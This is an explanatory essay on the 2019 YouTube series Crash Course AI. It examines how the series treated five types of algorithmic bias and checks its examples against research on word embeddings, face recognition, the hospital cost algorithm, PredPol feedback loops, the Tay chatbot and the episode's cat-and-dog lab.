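# Crash Course AI (2019) on algorithmic bias, fairness and the effects of AI on society

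## The 2019 series, its audience and the terms it taught

Crash Course is an American educational channel on YouTube. The brothers John and Hank Green launched it in January 2012 with courses on world history and biology, and their company, Complexly, produces it. Each course covers one subject in short, fast lessons with a host and animations. Since 2015 PBS Digital Studios, the web-video arm of the American public broadcaster PBS, has co-produced many of the courses. One of these, *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, came out in the second half of 2019, about three years before the release of the chatbot ChatGPT.

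According to KET's *How YouTube Knows What You Should Watch* (2019), an episode page from Kentucky's public television network, the first of the 20 episodes premiered on 9 August 2019 and the last on 27 December. A new one appeared every Friday but one. The shortest, on robotics, lasts just under 10 minutes, and the longest, a coding lesson on handwriting, lasts almost 17. The whole course takes a little over four hours. The host is Jabril Ashe, who also had his own YouTube channel. His co-host is John-Green-bot, a robot that bears the founder's name and plays a pupil who makes mistakes as Ashe trains it. Five episodes are "labs" with working code that viewers can follow along with. Besides PBS, viewers helped pay for the series through monthly donations on Patreon, according to the video description of Crash Course's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*.

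### Who wrote it

Computer scientists Lana Yarosh, Yonatan Bisk and Tim Weninger wrote the scripts. Yarosh had taught at the University of Minnesota since 2014 and studies how people, including children, interact with computers. Weninger is presumably the Notre Dame professor of that name, who studies how people create and consume information in online social systems, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Timothy Weninger*. If so, two of the three writers had a professional interest in how computing affects its users.

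Class Central, a directory of online courses, claims that the series is based on a "university-level curriculum". PolyU, a Hong Kong university, uses the same wording in the *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence* entry of its catalogue of open teaching materials. Because the two entries share a text, they count as one piece of evidence, and neither Class Central nor PolyU names the university or the curriculum. The claim is plausible, at least for the choice of topics, because academics wrote the series.

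An earlier Crash Course series gives some idea of how such scripts are written. Harrison, in *Crash Course Computer Science*, recalls pitching a computing course to John Green at the 2016 World Economic Forum. Harrison and a colleague, Amy Ogan, then planned and wrote 40 episodes for 2017, totalling just under 100,000 words, or about 2,500 per episode. They chose not to teach programming in any depth because they thought video was the wrong medium for it, whereas the AI series did teach it, in its labs. The computing episodes had drawn 18 million views by August 2019, when the AI series began, so the newer course had a large existing audience to draw on.

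### Where society enters the course

Crash Course introduced the series by saying that AI could do amazing things but that there was "also great potential for peril", so both developers and non-developers needed to understand it. However, the titles of episodes 2 to 13 are all technical, from supervised learning to game playing, and social questions come mostly in the last third of the series.

| Episode | Premiere (2019) | Length | Subject |
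|---|---|---|---|
| 14, Humans and AI Working Together | 15 November | 9:56 | What people and AI systems can do jointly |
| 15, How YouTube Knows What You Should Watch | 22 November | 10:19 | Recommender systems, their strengths and why they often fail |
| 17, Web Search | 6 December | 11:08 | Search engines as AI systems |
| 18, Algorithmic Bias and Fairness | 13 December | 10:56 | Five common types of algorithmic bias |
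| 19, Cats vs Dogs? (lab) | 20 December | 13:01 | Building a model to choose a pet, and checking it for bias |
| 20, The Future of Artificial Intelligence | 27 December | 10:50 | What AI can do so far and where it may be going |

Episode 16, which falls between these, is a lab on recommending films. Episodes 18 and 19 together last 24 minutes, about a tenth of the course, but the stated learning goals give the subject more weight. Of the five that Class Central lists, one is to understand the causes of algorithmic bias and audit datasets for several of them, and another is to reason about how advances in AI may affect the world and the viewer's own life, "for better or for worse".

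### The starting position of episode 1

Ashe opens the first episode, PBS's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), with examples of AI that viewers already encounter. It helps banks decide on loans, helps doctors diagnose patients, and completes words on a phone. He soon adds that AI helps set car insurance prices, and that a program may screen a college or job application before any human sees it.

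Ashe then lists people's hopes and fears about AI. Self-driving cars could end car accidents, and the elderly could get excellent personal care. The fears are constant surveillance by a "Big Brother government", automation that takes all our jobs, and robots that try to kill everyone. He asks Siri, Apple's voice assistant, about the killer robots, and it fails to interpret the question. From this he concludes that "those are still distant futures".

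Siri's failure makes a good joke, but it is evidence mainly about open-ended conversation, and perhaps about robot uprisings, which would seem to need machines of broad ability. Surveillance and job loss don't need such machines. A program that can pick one person out of many photographs is already useful for surveillance, and Ashe demonstrates one in the same episode, when John-Green-bot looks at a new selfie and correctly identifies him. A narrow program can also take over part of a job. The series returned to both subjects in its final episode.

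Ashe defines AI modestly, as a machine's ability to interpret data, possibly learn from them, and use the result to adapt and reach specific goals. This definition includes advertising systems and robot vacuum cleaners. He is also sceptical of grand forecasts. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years, but Ashe says that in 2019 "we're not even close".

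The episode credits the revival of AI to faster computers and to the data that people produce online. Ashe presents the IBM 7090 as the most advanced computer at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, but IBM did not deliver that machine until 1959. He also describes the field as more or less frozen until about 2010, which leaves out the spam filters and speech recognisers of the preceding years. Neither slip affects what he says about society. He points out that people generate data when they like a video, and also when they apply for a car loan or show a passport at an airport, often without knowing how, why or whether a program will use it.

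Ashe responds to that unease by offering viewers knowledge. With it, he tells them, "we can make small decisions that will help guide the AI revolution". He does not say which decisions. A viewer can change an app's privacy settings, but a loan applicant has no say in which model the bank runs, and the first episode mentions no law, regulator or duty on companies that might help. Understanding AI is probably necessary for guiding it, but the episode comes close to presenting that understanding as enough.

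### The terms

The photo demonstration illustrates much of the vocabulary that the later episodes rely on. The photographs, some of Ashe and some not, are the training data, the examples from which a machine-learning system learns patterns. Each photograph has a label, which is the answer the model must learn to predict, here "Jabril" or "not Jabril". A model can only give the kinds of answers it has learned, so when Ashe asks the robot why anyone would choose a bagel over a donut, it replies, "You are Jabril." Labels also usually come from people. In Ashe's other example, whether a food tastes good to humans, the label records somebody's taste, which the model will reproduce with no way to check it.

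The series covers supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples; unsupervised learning, in which it looks for groupings in unlabelled data; and reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and adjusts to the rewards that follow.

A feature is a measured input that a model uses to make its prediction. In episode 2, according to PBS SoCal's *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, John-Green-bot learns to tell donuts from bagels. Mass and diameter would be reasonable features for that task. An artificial neuron, the basic part of a neural network, multiplies each feature by a number, adds the results together with a constant, and gives an answer that depends on the total. One such neuron might compute:

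score = 0.1 × mass in grams − 0.5 × diameter in centimetres − 3

A bagel of 110 grams and 10 centimetres scores 11 − 5 − 3 = 3, and a donut of 60 grams and 9 centimetres scores 6 − 4.5 − 3 = −1.5. If the neuron labels every score above zero "bagel", it classifies both correctly. The multipliers, 0.1 and −0.5, are its weights. Engineers call the constant, −3, the bias, which has nothing to do with prejudice. In episode 18, "algorithmic bias" means that an AI system copies or exaggerates biases in the world or in its data.

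A neural network joins many such neurons, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others. Neurons between the features and the final answer form a hidden layer. In a network that reads handwriting, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels and the outputs are the possible letters. A hidden neuron might come to respond to a closed loop, which helps to separate an "o" from a "c", without anyone assigning it that role. During training the computer compares the network's answer with the label, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. This procedure, backpropagation, is the subject of episode 4. A bank that used a large network might struggle to tell an applicant why it rejected them, partly because the decision depends on thousands of weights that were set by this procedure and not chosen by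 a person.

To find out whether a model has learned something general, developers split their examples into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy on examples it has not seen. With 1,000 handwriting samples, they might train on 800 and test on 200. A good overall score can still hide poor accuracy for a smaller group. Suppose that 180 of the test samples come from right-handed writers and 20 from left-handed writers, and that the model reads 171 of the first group correctly but only 10 of the second. Its overall accuracy is 90.5 percent, but it misreads half of the left-handed writers' samples. If the test set contained only the right-handed writers' samples, the score would be 95 percent.

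The remaining term, "protected class", comes from law. It means a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, on which the law forbids discrimination in areas like hiring and housing. An American landlord may turn down a tenant over unpaid rent but not over religion. Handedness is not a protected class, so the failure in the handwriting example would make for a poor product, but the same pattern across racial groups in a hiring system could be illegal.

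### Who the series was for

Catalogues for teachers differ somewhat on the level. *Crash Course Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the resource directory of AI4K12, an American initiative for teaching AI in schools, recommends the series for "Middle school and up". *Cats Vs Dogs?*, a review on the teachers' site Lesson Planet, places the lab in episode 19 higher, at grade 9 (about age 14) to higher education. It adds that learners should already know about neural networks and bias from the earlier videos and that the lab requires a Google account, so a teacher who wants a single lesson on bias can't start with the lab. The higher level seems more realistic for the coding, and the middle-school level for episodes such as the first.

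It is harder to tell how many classes used the series. Lesson Planet's *Crash Course*, a teacher's collection of all 20 videos, recommends them for classroom or remote learning. In 2026 the site showed 255 views and 45 saves for the collection, and 9 views and 3 downloads for the separate entry on episode 19. These figures cover only one site and are a poor guide to viewing on YouTube. Complexly's *About Crash Course*, an undated description of the whole channel, says that around 65 percent of viewers are not enrolled in a related class. Most Crash Course viewers, then, watch by choice and have no teacher to add what an episode leaves out. None of this evidence comes from a study of classes that used the AI videos, so it cannot show what pupils learned from them.

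School teaching about AI was new in 2019. AI4K12, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence and the Computer Science Teachers Association had set up the year before, was organising the subject around "Five Big Ideas": perception, representation and reasoning, learning, natural interaction, and societal impact. The Crash Course syllabus fits that scheme fairly well, with societal impact as one theme among several. Blakeley Payne's AI ethics curriculum for middle schools, which the MIT Media Lab released the same year, started with societal impact and taught the technique and the social problem in the same exercise. Pupils trained a classifier on a lopsided set of cat and dog pictures and saw it do worse on one animal, and they redesigned YouTube with different users' interests in mind.

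Crash Course AI looks unusual among YouTube introductions to AI for covering bias at all. Engelmann, Choksi and colleagues (2024), in *Visions of a Discipline*, examined the 20 most watched introductory AI courses on YouTube, which comprised 92 hours of video with about 49 million views. Seventeen did not mention ethics, and only one discussed bias in the social sense; elsewhere the word meant the constant in an artificial neuron. The sample excluded videos shorter than 15 minutes, which rules out nearly all of the Crash Course episodes, so the result is only a baseline for comparison with the series.

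Episode 1 shares some habits with those courses. Ashe also compares an untrained AI to a baby and presents abundant data and fast computers as the reasons AI matters now. He focuses on how much data a system needs rather than whose data it is. Only 7 of the 20 courses addressed any limitations of AI, but Ashe shows within minutes what his own face recogniser cannot do. Engelmann and colleagues recommend raising ethical problems alongside the technical concepts that cause them. Crash Course gave bias a full lesson but did not release it until 13 December, sixteen weeks after the episode on neural networks.

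## Five kinds of algorithmic bias and the cases behind them

Ashe opens *Algorithmic Bias and Fairness* (2019), episode 18 of the Crash Course series, by distinguishing bias from discrimination. Everyone has biases, because brains look for patterns. A person who has seen only tiny dogs, for example, may find a Great Dane unnatural. Discrimination means treating a group unfairly, and people can prevent it. He then lists "at least 5 types" of algorithmic bias. Training data can reflect biases in society, contain too few examples of a group, or miss the quality that matters. An algorithm can also influence the data it later receives, and people can corrupt the data on purpose.

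Ashe illustrates all five types with real cases but gives no author or title for any study, so viewers can only infer the sources. Most of the cases are easy to recognise.

### Data that reflects society

An AI trained on news articles or books will link "nurse" with women and "programmer" with men, Ashe says, and a Google image search shows the same split. The claim about text probably comes from research on word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that a program works out from the words that appear near it. Words with similar uses get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors capture relations, so that "man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding trained on Google News, with 300 numbers for each word, and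 found that the same arithmetic gives:

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker

"Nurse" was the second most female occupation in that embedding, after "homemaker". In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) used vectors from 840 billion words of web text to measure whether words for jobs were closer to male or to female words. According to Princeton University's *Biased bots* (2017), one of their lists included "programmer" and another included "nurse", so their study is the most likely source of Ashe's pair.

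The claim about images matches the findings of Kay, Matuszek and Munson in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They compared the top 100 Google images for each of 45 occupations in 2013 with American employment statistics. The images slightly exaggerated stereotypes and slightly underrepresented women, so for a job held equally by women and men, about 45 percent of the people pictured would be women. The gap was much larger for some jobs. The University of Washington (2015) reported that women made up 27 percent of American chief executives but 11 percent of those in the images. But for nurse practitioners, 86 percent of whom were women, the images came within five percentage points of the real share.

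A page of mostly female nurses can therefore be roughly accurate. Caliskan and colleagues likewise found that some associations in text reflect who holds which jobs. Such an association is harmless in a table of statistics but could do a lot of harm in a program that ranks applicants for a nursing post. Ashe's definition of algorithmic bias covers both accurate and distorted associations, but he doesn't tell viewers how to distinguish them.

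He also suggests that AI could be "spreading hidden biases to more human brains", and there was evidence for that. Kay and colleagues asked people to estimate the share of women in various jobs. Two weeks later, they showed the same people altered search results and asked again. The results accounted for about 7 percent of the second estimate. This is a small effect from a single exposure, and the researchers didn't test whether it lasted.

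Image generators have since produced more extreme versions of Ashe's two examples. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) made 8,000 pictures with four generations of Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Between 97 and 100 percent of the programmers looked male, depending on the version, although women hold 22 percent of American programming jobs. Across all 20 occupations, the male share was 77 percent in the oldest version, 81 percent in the third and 70 percent in the newest. *Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models, all of which drew every nurse as a woman. Results for surgeons varied more between models. One drew 77 percent of them as women, and its share of male surgeons rose from 5 percent when the prompt asked for a "beautiful" portrait to 67 percent when it asked for a "corporate" one.

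Counting men and women can also miss a bias. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the American workforce has no systematic age gap between them. In their experiment with 459 people, searching Google for pictures of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

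### Proxies, and the paper on sexual orientation

Ashe warns that leaving race or gender out of the data doesn't prevent discrimination, because other features can carry the same information. He calls these correlated features; researchers usually call them proxies. A zip code can indicate race in a segregated city, and purchase history can indicate gender. Ashe gives no case for zip codes, but in 2016 Bloomberg reporters David Ingold and Spencer Soper mapped Amazon's same-day delivery areas and found that in Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in one. Amazon said it considered factors such as the number of Prime customers nearby, not race.

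Ashe's third proxy comes from "a controversial 2017 paper", clearly the one by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford. They trained a classifier on 35,326 photographs from an American dating site. Given one photograph each of a gay person and a straight person, it identified which was which 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges were right 61 and 54 percent of the time.

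These percentages are not the chance that the classifier is right about a stranger. In *Author Note*, their reply to critics, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 men the classifier ranks as most likely to be gay, 47 would be gay and 53 straight. This is nearly seven times better than picking at random, but the classifier would still be wrong about most of the 100.

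Critics mostly disputed what the classifier had detected. Wang and Kosinski emphasised face shape and argued that their results fitted a theory that prenatal hormones influence sexual orientation. Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, pointed instead to glasses, make-up, beards and the angle at which people take selfies. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that seven yes/no questions about such habits could distinguish lesbian from straight women in 70 percent of pairs, almost the same rate as the classifier achieved from one photograph. Kosinski and Wang answered that the outline of the face alone gave over 70 percent accuracy for men and over 60 percent for women. They added that the threat to privacy would remain even if grooming fully explained the results.

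Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the original study on 20,910 new photographs and got an accuracy of 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women. Head angle showed no correlation with orientation, which weakens the selfie explanation. But a model given only heavily blurred pictures still reached 63 and 72 percent, so colour and brightness alone carry much of the information. Leuner left open how much was due to face shape and how much to grooming. Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, treat the original study as a revival of physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from faces, and object to using a model's accuracy to support a theory about causes.

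Ashe's wording largely avoids this argument. He says that orientation correlates with "characteristics of a social media profile photo", which could include glasses as well as jaws. Either can serve as a proxy, whatever the reason for the correlation. His only slip is to call them social media photos, since most came from a dating site. Wang and Kosinski studied only white people who described themselves as gay or straight, so the figures may not hold for anyone else.

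### Too few examples of a group

Training reduces a model's total error, and a group that supplies few of the training examples has little influence on that total. Ashe says many face recognition systems learn from far more white faces than other faces. His example is a passport photo checker that had "a lot of trouble" with people of Asian descent. This is almost certainly a New Zealand case that Reuters reported in December 2016. Richard Lee, a 22-year-old man of Asian descent, submitted a photograph with his eyes open, and the government's online checker marked them as closed. Officials blamed shadows and said about a fifth of all photographs submitted online failed.

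One rejected photograph can't show that a system fails a whole group, so Ashe made more of this case than it supports. Better evidence came in 2020, when the BBC put more than 1,000 photographs of politicians through the British passport checker. It flagged 22 percent of the photographs of darker-skinned women and 9 percent of those of lighter-skinned men. Ashe's other example is a programmer whose drone for IBM can't recognise his face because his skin is too dark. Ashe seems to be describing his own experience, though he gives no details.

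The best-known research on the subject is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru. They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 and 86.2 percent of two standard collections of faces, so they assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They used it to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender. Error rates were as high as 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, but no higher than 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

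This supports Ashe's concern but not quite his explanation, because the two collections were benchmarks, which developers use to test their systems, and the companies had not published their training data. A lopsided benchmark can hide a failure, as in the handwriting example. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percent and IBM's from 34.7 to 17 percent.

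Guessing gender is also a different task from recognising a person. The American standards agency NIST published a much larger study of recognition on 19 December 2019, six days after the episode. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. They focused particularly on false positives, in which a program wrongly matches photographs of two different people. For many algorithms, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, but some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that Ashe was right about the influence of training data.

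Face recognition has become much more accurate since 2019, but false positive rates now published by NIST still vary widely by age, sex and region of birth for many algorithms. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on an algorithm that police used to search their national database. At one setting, the algorithm returned false positives in 0.04 percent of searches for white people, 4 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people.

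### A measure that misses the real quality

Ashe asks viewers to rate their relationship with a sibling as a number to show that some things are hard to quantify. Developers who face this problem often settle for something easier to measure. His example is automated essay grading, where programs measure sentence length, vocabulary and grammar because they can't measure clarity or creativity directly. He says MIT students wrote a program whose nonsense essays got high marks.

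That program is BABEL, which Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, built in 2014 with students from MIT and Harvard. A user enters up to three keywords, and BABEL returns grammatical but meaningless paragraphs full of rare words. Its essays got high marks from e-rater, a program the testing company ETS uses to help score the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. Ashe also mentions the SAT, but human readers scored SAT essays. The GRE also used a human reader, who would probably have caught a nonsense essay in a real exam.

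ETS researchers Aoife Cahill, Martin Chodorow and Michael Flor responded in 2018 by describing a filter that detects BABEL essays. The same year, ETS scientist Nitin Madnani told the broadcaster NPR that a student who could meet all of the system's criteria would simply be writing well. BABEL is a counterexample, since its essays met those criteria but were nonsense.

The essays show that a measure can be wrong, but not that it is unfair to anyone in particular. Ashe could have shown unfairness with ETS's own research. In 2012, Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali reported that e-rater gave higher scores than human readers did to test-takers from mainland China, and lower scores to African Americans.

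A stronger example had appeared in *Science* on 25 October 2019, seven weeks before the episode. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the program was trained to predict the cost of each patient's care. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. The program predicted costs accurately, so it rated Black patients as healthier than they were.

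The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. Among those with scores high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the program had ranked people by illness, the Black share of that group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The program didn't use race as a feature. The bias came from the choice of label, so more data of the same kind wouldn't have helped. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a label that combined health with cost, the bias fell by 84 percent.

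### Feedback loops

Ashe's fourth type of bias arises when a system's output affects the data it later learns from. He describes PredPol, a program for directing police patrols, as a "drug crime prediction algorithm" in use since 2012 in cities including Los Angeles and Chicago. He says it sent officers to neighbourhoods with large racial minority populations, and arrests there rose. Those arrests were fed back into the program, which sent officers there again. He compares this to a school principal who checks homework only for pupils with bad grades.

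The case probably comes from Kristian Lum and William Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016), and Ashe seems to have mistaken their simulation for a description of the product. PredPol's customers used it mainly for offences such as burglary and car theft. It did not predict drug crime, which the company said it excluded because of the risk of bias. Los Angeles did use PredPol, but Chicago's best-known system was a list of people scored on their risk of involvement in a shooting.

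Lum and Isaac wanted to know what would happen if police applied such a program to drugs. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They estimated where drug users lived in Oakland, California, from a national health survey and census data. Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city.
2. They mapped the drug crimes that police had recorded in 2010. These were concentrated in a few poorer, largely non-white areas.
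3. They gave the police records to PredPol's published algorithm, which chose places to patrol for each day of 2011. It would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.
4. They assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The predictions then became more and more concentrated on the same places.

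Danielle Ensign and colleagues, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), explained the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Suppose past arrests have filled it with 60 red balls for neighbourhood A and 40 black ones for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood of that colour and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

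Suppose also that a patrol has a 50 percent chance of finding a crime in either place. A receives 60 percent of the patrols and therefore, on average, 60 percent of the new balls. The data will keep suggesting that A has more crime, however long the police collect them. If the chance in A is 60 percent instead, A's expected share of the next new ball is:

(0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.36 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 64 percent

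A's share of the urn then tends to grow, which brings it more patrols and more balls. In the long run nearly every patrol goes to A, even though its crime rate is only slightly higher. The researchers propose giving less weight to crimes discovered where patrols are frequent. If 60 percent of the balls were red, the police would add a ball for a crime discovered in A 40 percent of the time and for one in B 60 percent of the time. The mix of balls then settles at the true ratio of crime between the two places.

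The company defended PredPol by saying it used only the type, place and time of reported crimes, not arrests or personal information. This matters for the urn model because people report burglaries whether or not an officer is nearby, whereas police mostly discover drug offences by patrolling. Ensign and colleagues found that using reported crimes weakens the feedback loop but doesn't necessarily remove it. Reports can also be biased if some neighbourhoods call the police less often.

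*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler, analysed a field trial in Los Angeles in which officers' patrol maps came from either the algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random each day. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Officers made more arrests in the places the algorithm chose, but not after the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol, so they had an interest in the result. The trial compared the algorithm only with human analysts, whose maps could have had the same bias.

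PredPol lost customers soon after the episode. Los Angeles stopped using it in April 2020, citing the cost, and Santa Cruz, one of its first customers, banned predictive policing that June. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Later that year the news sites The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million of its predictions and found that they fell disproportionately on Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. The Markup reported in 2023 that fewer than 100 of 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, matched a crime that police later recorded. Geolitica closed at the end of that year, and SoundThinking, which makes gunshot detectors, took over some of its staff and patents.

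### Deliberate manipulation

Ashe's last type of bias is sabotage. Microsoft released the chatbot Xiaoice in China in 2014, and he says it had "over 40 million conversations with no incidents". In March 2016, Microsoft released a similar bot, Tay, on Twitter. Tay learned partly from its conversations, and users could also get it to repeat what they wrote. Ashe says that within 12 hours it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages after a coordinated attack.

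The "40 million" figure appears to be a misreading. Peter Lee, a vice-president at Microsoft, wrote in an apology two days after Tay's launch that about 40 million people were using Xiaoice, which implies far more conversations. Xiaoice was also not free of incidents by 2019, since the Chinese company Tencent had removed it from its QQ messaging service in 2017 after it told users that its dream was to go to America. The 12-hour figure is plausible because Microsoft took Tay offline about 16 hours after its release, but Lee mentioned only an attack in the first 24 hours.

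Researchers have sometimes grouped Tay with the other cases. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) lists it next to word embeddings as an example of bias learned from human language. Both reproduced prejudice from their data, but the news articles behind the embeddings reflect how many people ordinarily write, while a small group wrote to Tay in order to corrupt it. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and attackers can use it against any system that learns from data, including a spam filter that has nothing to do with protected classes. A larger or more representative sample would not necessarily have protected Tay, because its developers needed to control which messages it could learn from or repeat.

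## The hiring example, the pet lab and the fairness research of the time

After the five types of bias, episode 18 shows a cartoon about hiring. A magazine called Robots Weekly uses an AI system named HireMe! to recommend applicants, and John-Green-bot applies to be an editor. By chance, the magazine has fired the last two people named John, and three more Johns didn't make it through its hiring process. HireMe! gives John-Green-bot a 24 percent chance of working there in three years, so the manager rejects him. According to Crash Course, the rejection is then added to the system's data and lowers the odds for the next John.

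The prediction also helps make itself true. The manager turned John-Green-bot away, so he won't be working at Robots Weekly in three years and the forecast will look correct. Nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. In the lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) notes that models built on tainted past decisions can pass standard evaluations, because the evaluations treat those same decisions as the right answers.

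Ashe adds that HireMe! may link older age with knowing less about digital technology and so recommend younger people. He calls this illegal discrimination and says the link may be false, since John-Green-bot is "almost 40" and runs a blog. But the main American federal law against age discrimination at work wouldn't cover someone that age, because it protects only people aged 40 or over.

Ashe doesn't mention the closest real case, an experimental recruiting program at Amazon. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that the program learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and marked down those containing the word "women's". Amazon corrected for that word but disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

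### The pet lab

A week later, in episode 19, Ashe builds a biased system. He wants to know whether a cat or a dog would make him happier, so he asks 30 cat or dog owners whether their pet is cuddly, soft, quiet and energetic. These four yes/no answers are the features. The label is the answer to a fifth question, whether the pet makes its owner happy most of the time. To avoid bias, he pools the answers and leaves out which animal each person owns.

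Ashe then trains a neural network with one hidden layer of four neurons, passing through the training data 1,000 times. The network is small, but with the two outputs he describes it has 30 adjustable numbers, as many as there are survey responses. It predicts 85 percent of the training answers and 100 percent of the test answers correctly. Ashe is delighted until he enters some real pets from adoption websites. The model predicts no for a cuddly, soft, quiet animal and yes for an energetic one that is none of those things. It predicts yes for almost every dog and no for most cats.

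Ashe finds the cause by splitting the survey by species. Most cat owners are happy, but the survey includes few of them because he collected many of the responses in a park, where people walk dogs. None of the cats in the sample is energetic, so "energetic" has become a proxy for "dog". Owners of energetic pets are usually happy, while the other owners are a mix of happy and unhappy.

Ashe doesn't give the underlying counts, but these invented ones fit his description:

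| Pets | Number | Happy owners |
|---|---|---|
| Energetic dogs | 15 | 14 |
| Other dogs | 10 | 3 |
| Cats, none energetic | 5 | 4 |

In this data, 80 percent of cat owners are happy, compared with 68 percent of dog owners. Suppose a model predicts whether owners are happy using only whether their pets are energetic. Only 7 of the 15 pets that aren't energetic have happy owners, so the model's most accurate prediction for that group is "not happy". Its predictions are correct for 22 of the 30 owners, but only 1 of the 5 cat owners.

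Deleting the species labels made this worse. A model given the species could get 25 owners right by predicting "yes" for cats and energetic dogs and "no" for other dogs. Low energy goes with unhappy owners among these dogs but not among the cats, and a model without the labels has to treat cats and dogs alike.

The perfect test score didn't show that the model worked for cat owners either. Ashe doesn't say how many responses he set aside, but 85 percent would fit 17 correct answers out of 20, which would leave 10 for the test. A model that is right 85 percent of the time would get all 10 right by luck about one time in five. The test responses also came from the same park-heavy survey, so they probably included only one or two cats. A score of 100 percent means they included no happy cat owner whom the model predicted would be unhappy. More responses from the park would have made the score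 depend less on luck, but it still wouldn't have been a better measure of the model's accuracy for cat owners.

Ashe proposes surveying equal numbers of cat and dog owners and dropping "energetic", which he decides he doesn't need. Either change would correct the model's predictions for most of the cats in the invented survey. With 25 cat owners, 20 of them happy, most owners of low-energy pets would be happy, so the best guess for them would change to "yes". Without the energy question, the model would predict "yes" for everyone. In both cases it would be wrong about 7 of the 10 low-energy dogs, so either change moves some of the errors from one group to another.

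He also says his data should have matched the real world, but then proposes equal numbers of cat and dog owners, which would match it only if the two groups were equally common. Equal numbers are still a sensible choice, because a model trained on a representative sample can make poor predictions for a small group. The lab ends before he collects the new data, so viewers don't see whether the repairs work.

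### Testing the remedies

At the end of episode 18, Ashe advises viewers to expect bias and not to accept a result just because "the computer said so". He asks for transparency, which means being able to examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs and understand why it recommends something, but he admits that hidden layers are hard to interpret.

The lab is a useful test of this advice because Ashe wrote the code and owns all the data. He finds the fault by comparing the results for cats and dogs, without inspecting the network's weights. To make that comparison, he needs the labels he kept out of the model. Similarly, an employer can't tell whether a program rejects more women without knowing which applicants are women.

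This supports his next suggestion, to collect more data on protected classes. Xiang (2022) writes that machine-learning researchers widely regard "fairness through unawareness", or just removing protected characteristics, as naive. American housing officials had proposed shielding algorithms from some discrimination claims if they used neither protected characteristics nor close proxies, but removed the language on algorithms from the final rule. Cofone, a law professor, also considers blocking such attributes ineffective and would alter the training data to prevent discriminatory results.

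More data won't fix a badly chosen label, though, as with the hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a hiring example. An engineer trains a program on ratings that people gave earlier job candidates, then adds more data on women. Nothing changes because the ratings are biased, and HireMe! has the same problem.

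Ashe acknowledges that members of protected classes may worry about their privacy or about someone using the data to target them. He calls this a double-edged sword but doesn't discuss it further. One partial solution is to keep the sensitive data separate from the model and use them only to check it, as he could have done with the species labels. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows developers of high-risk systems to process some sensitive data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias.

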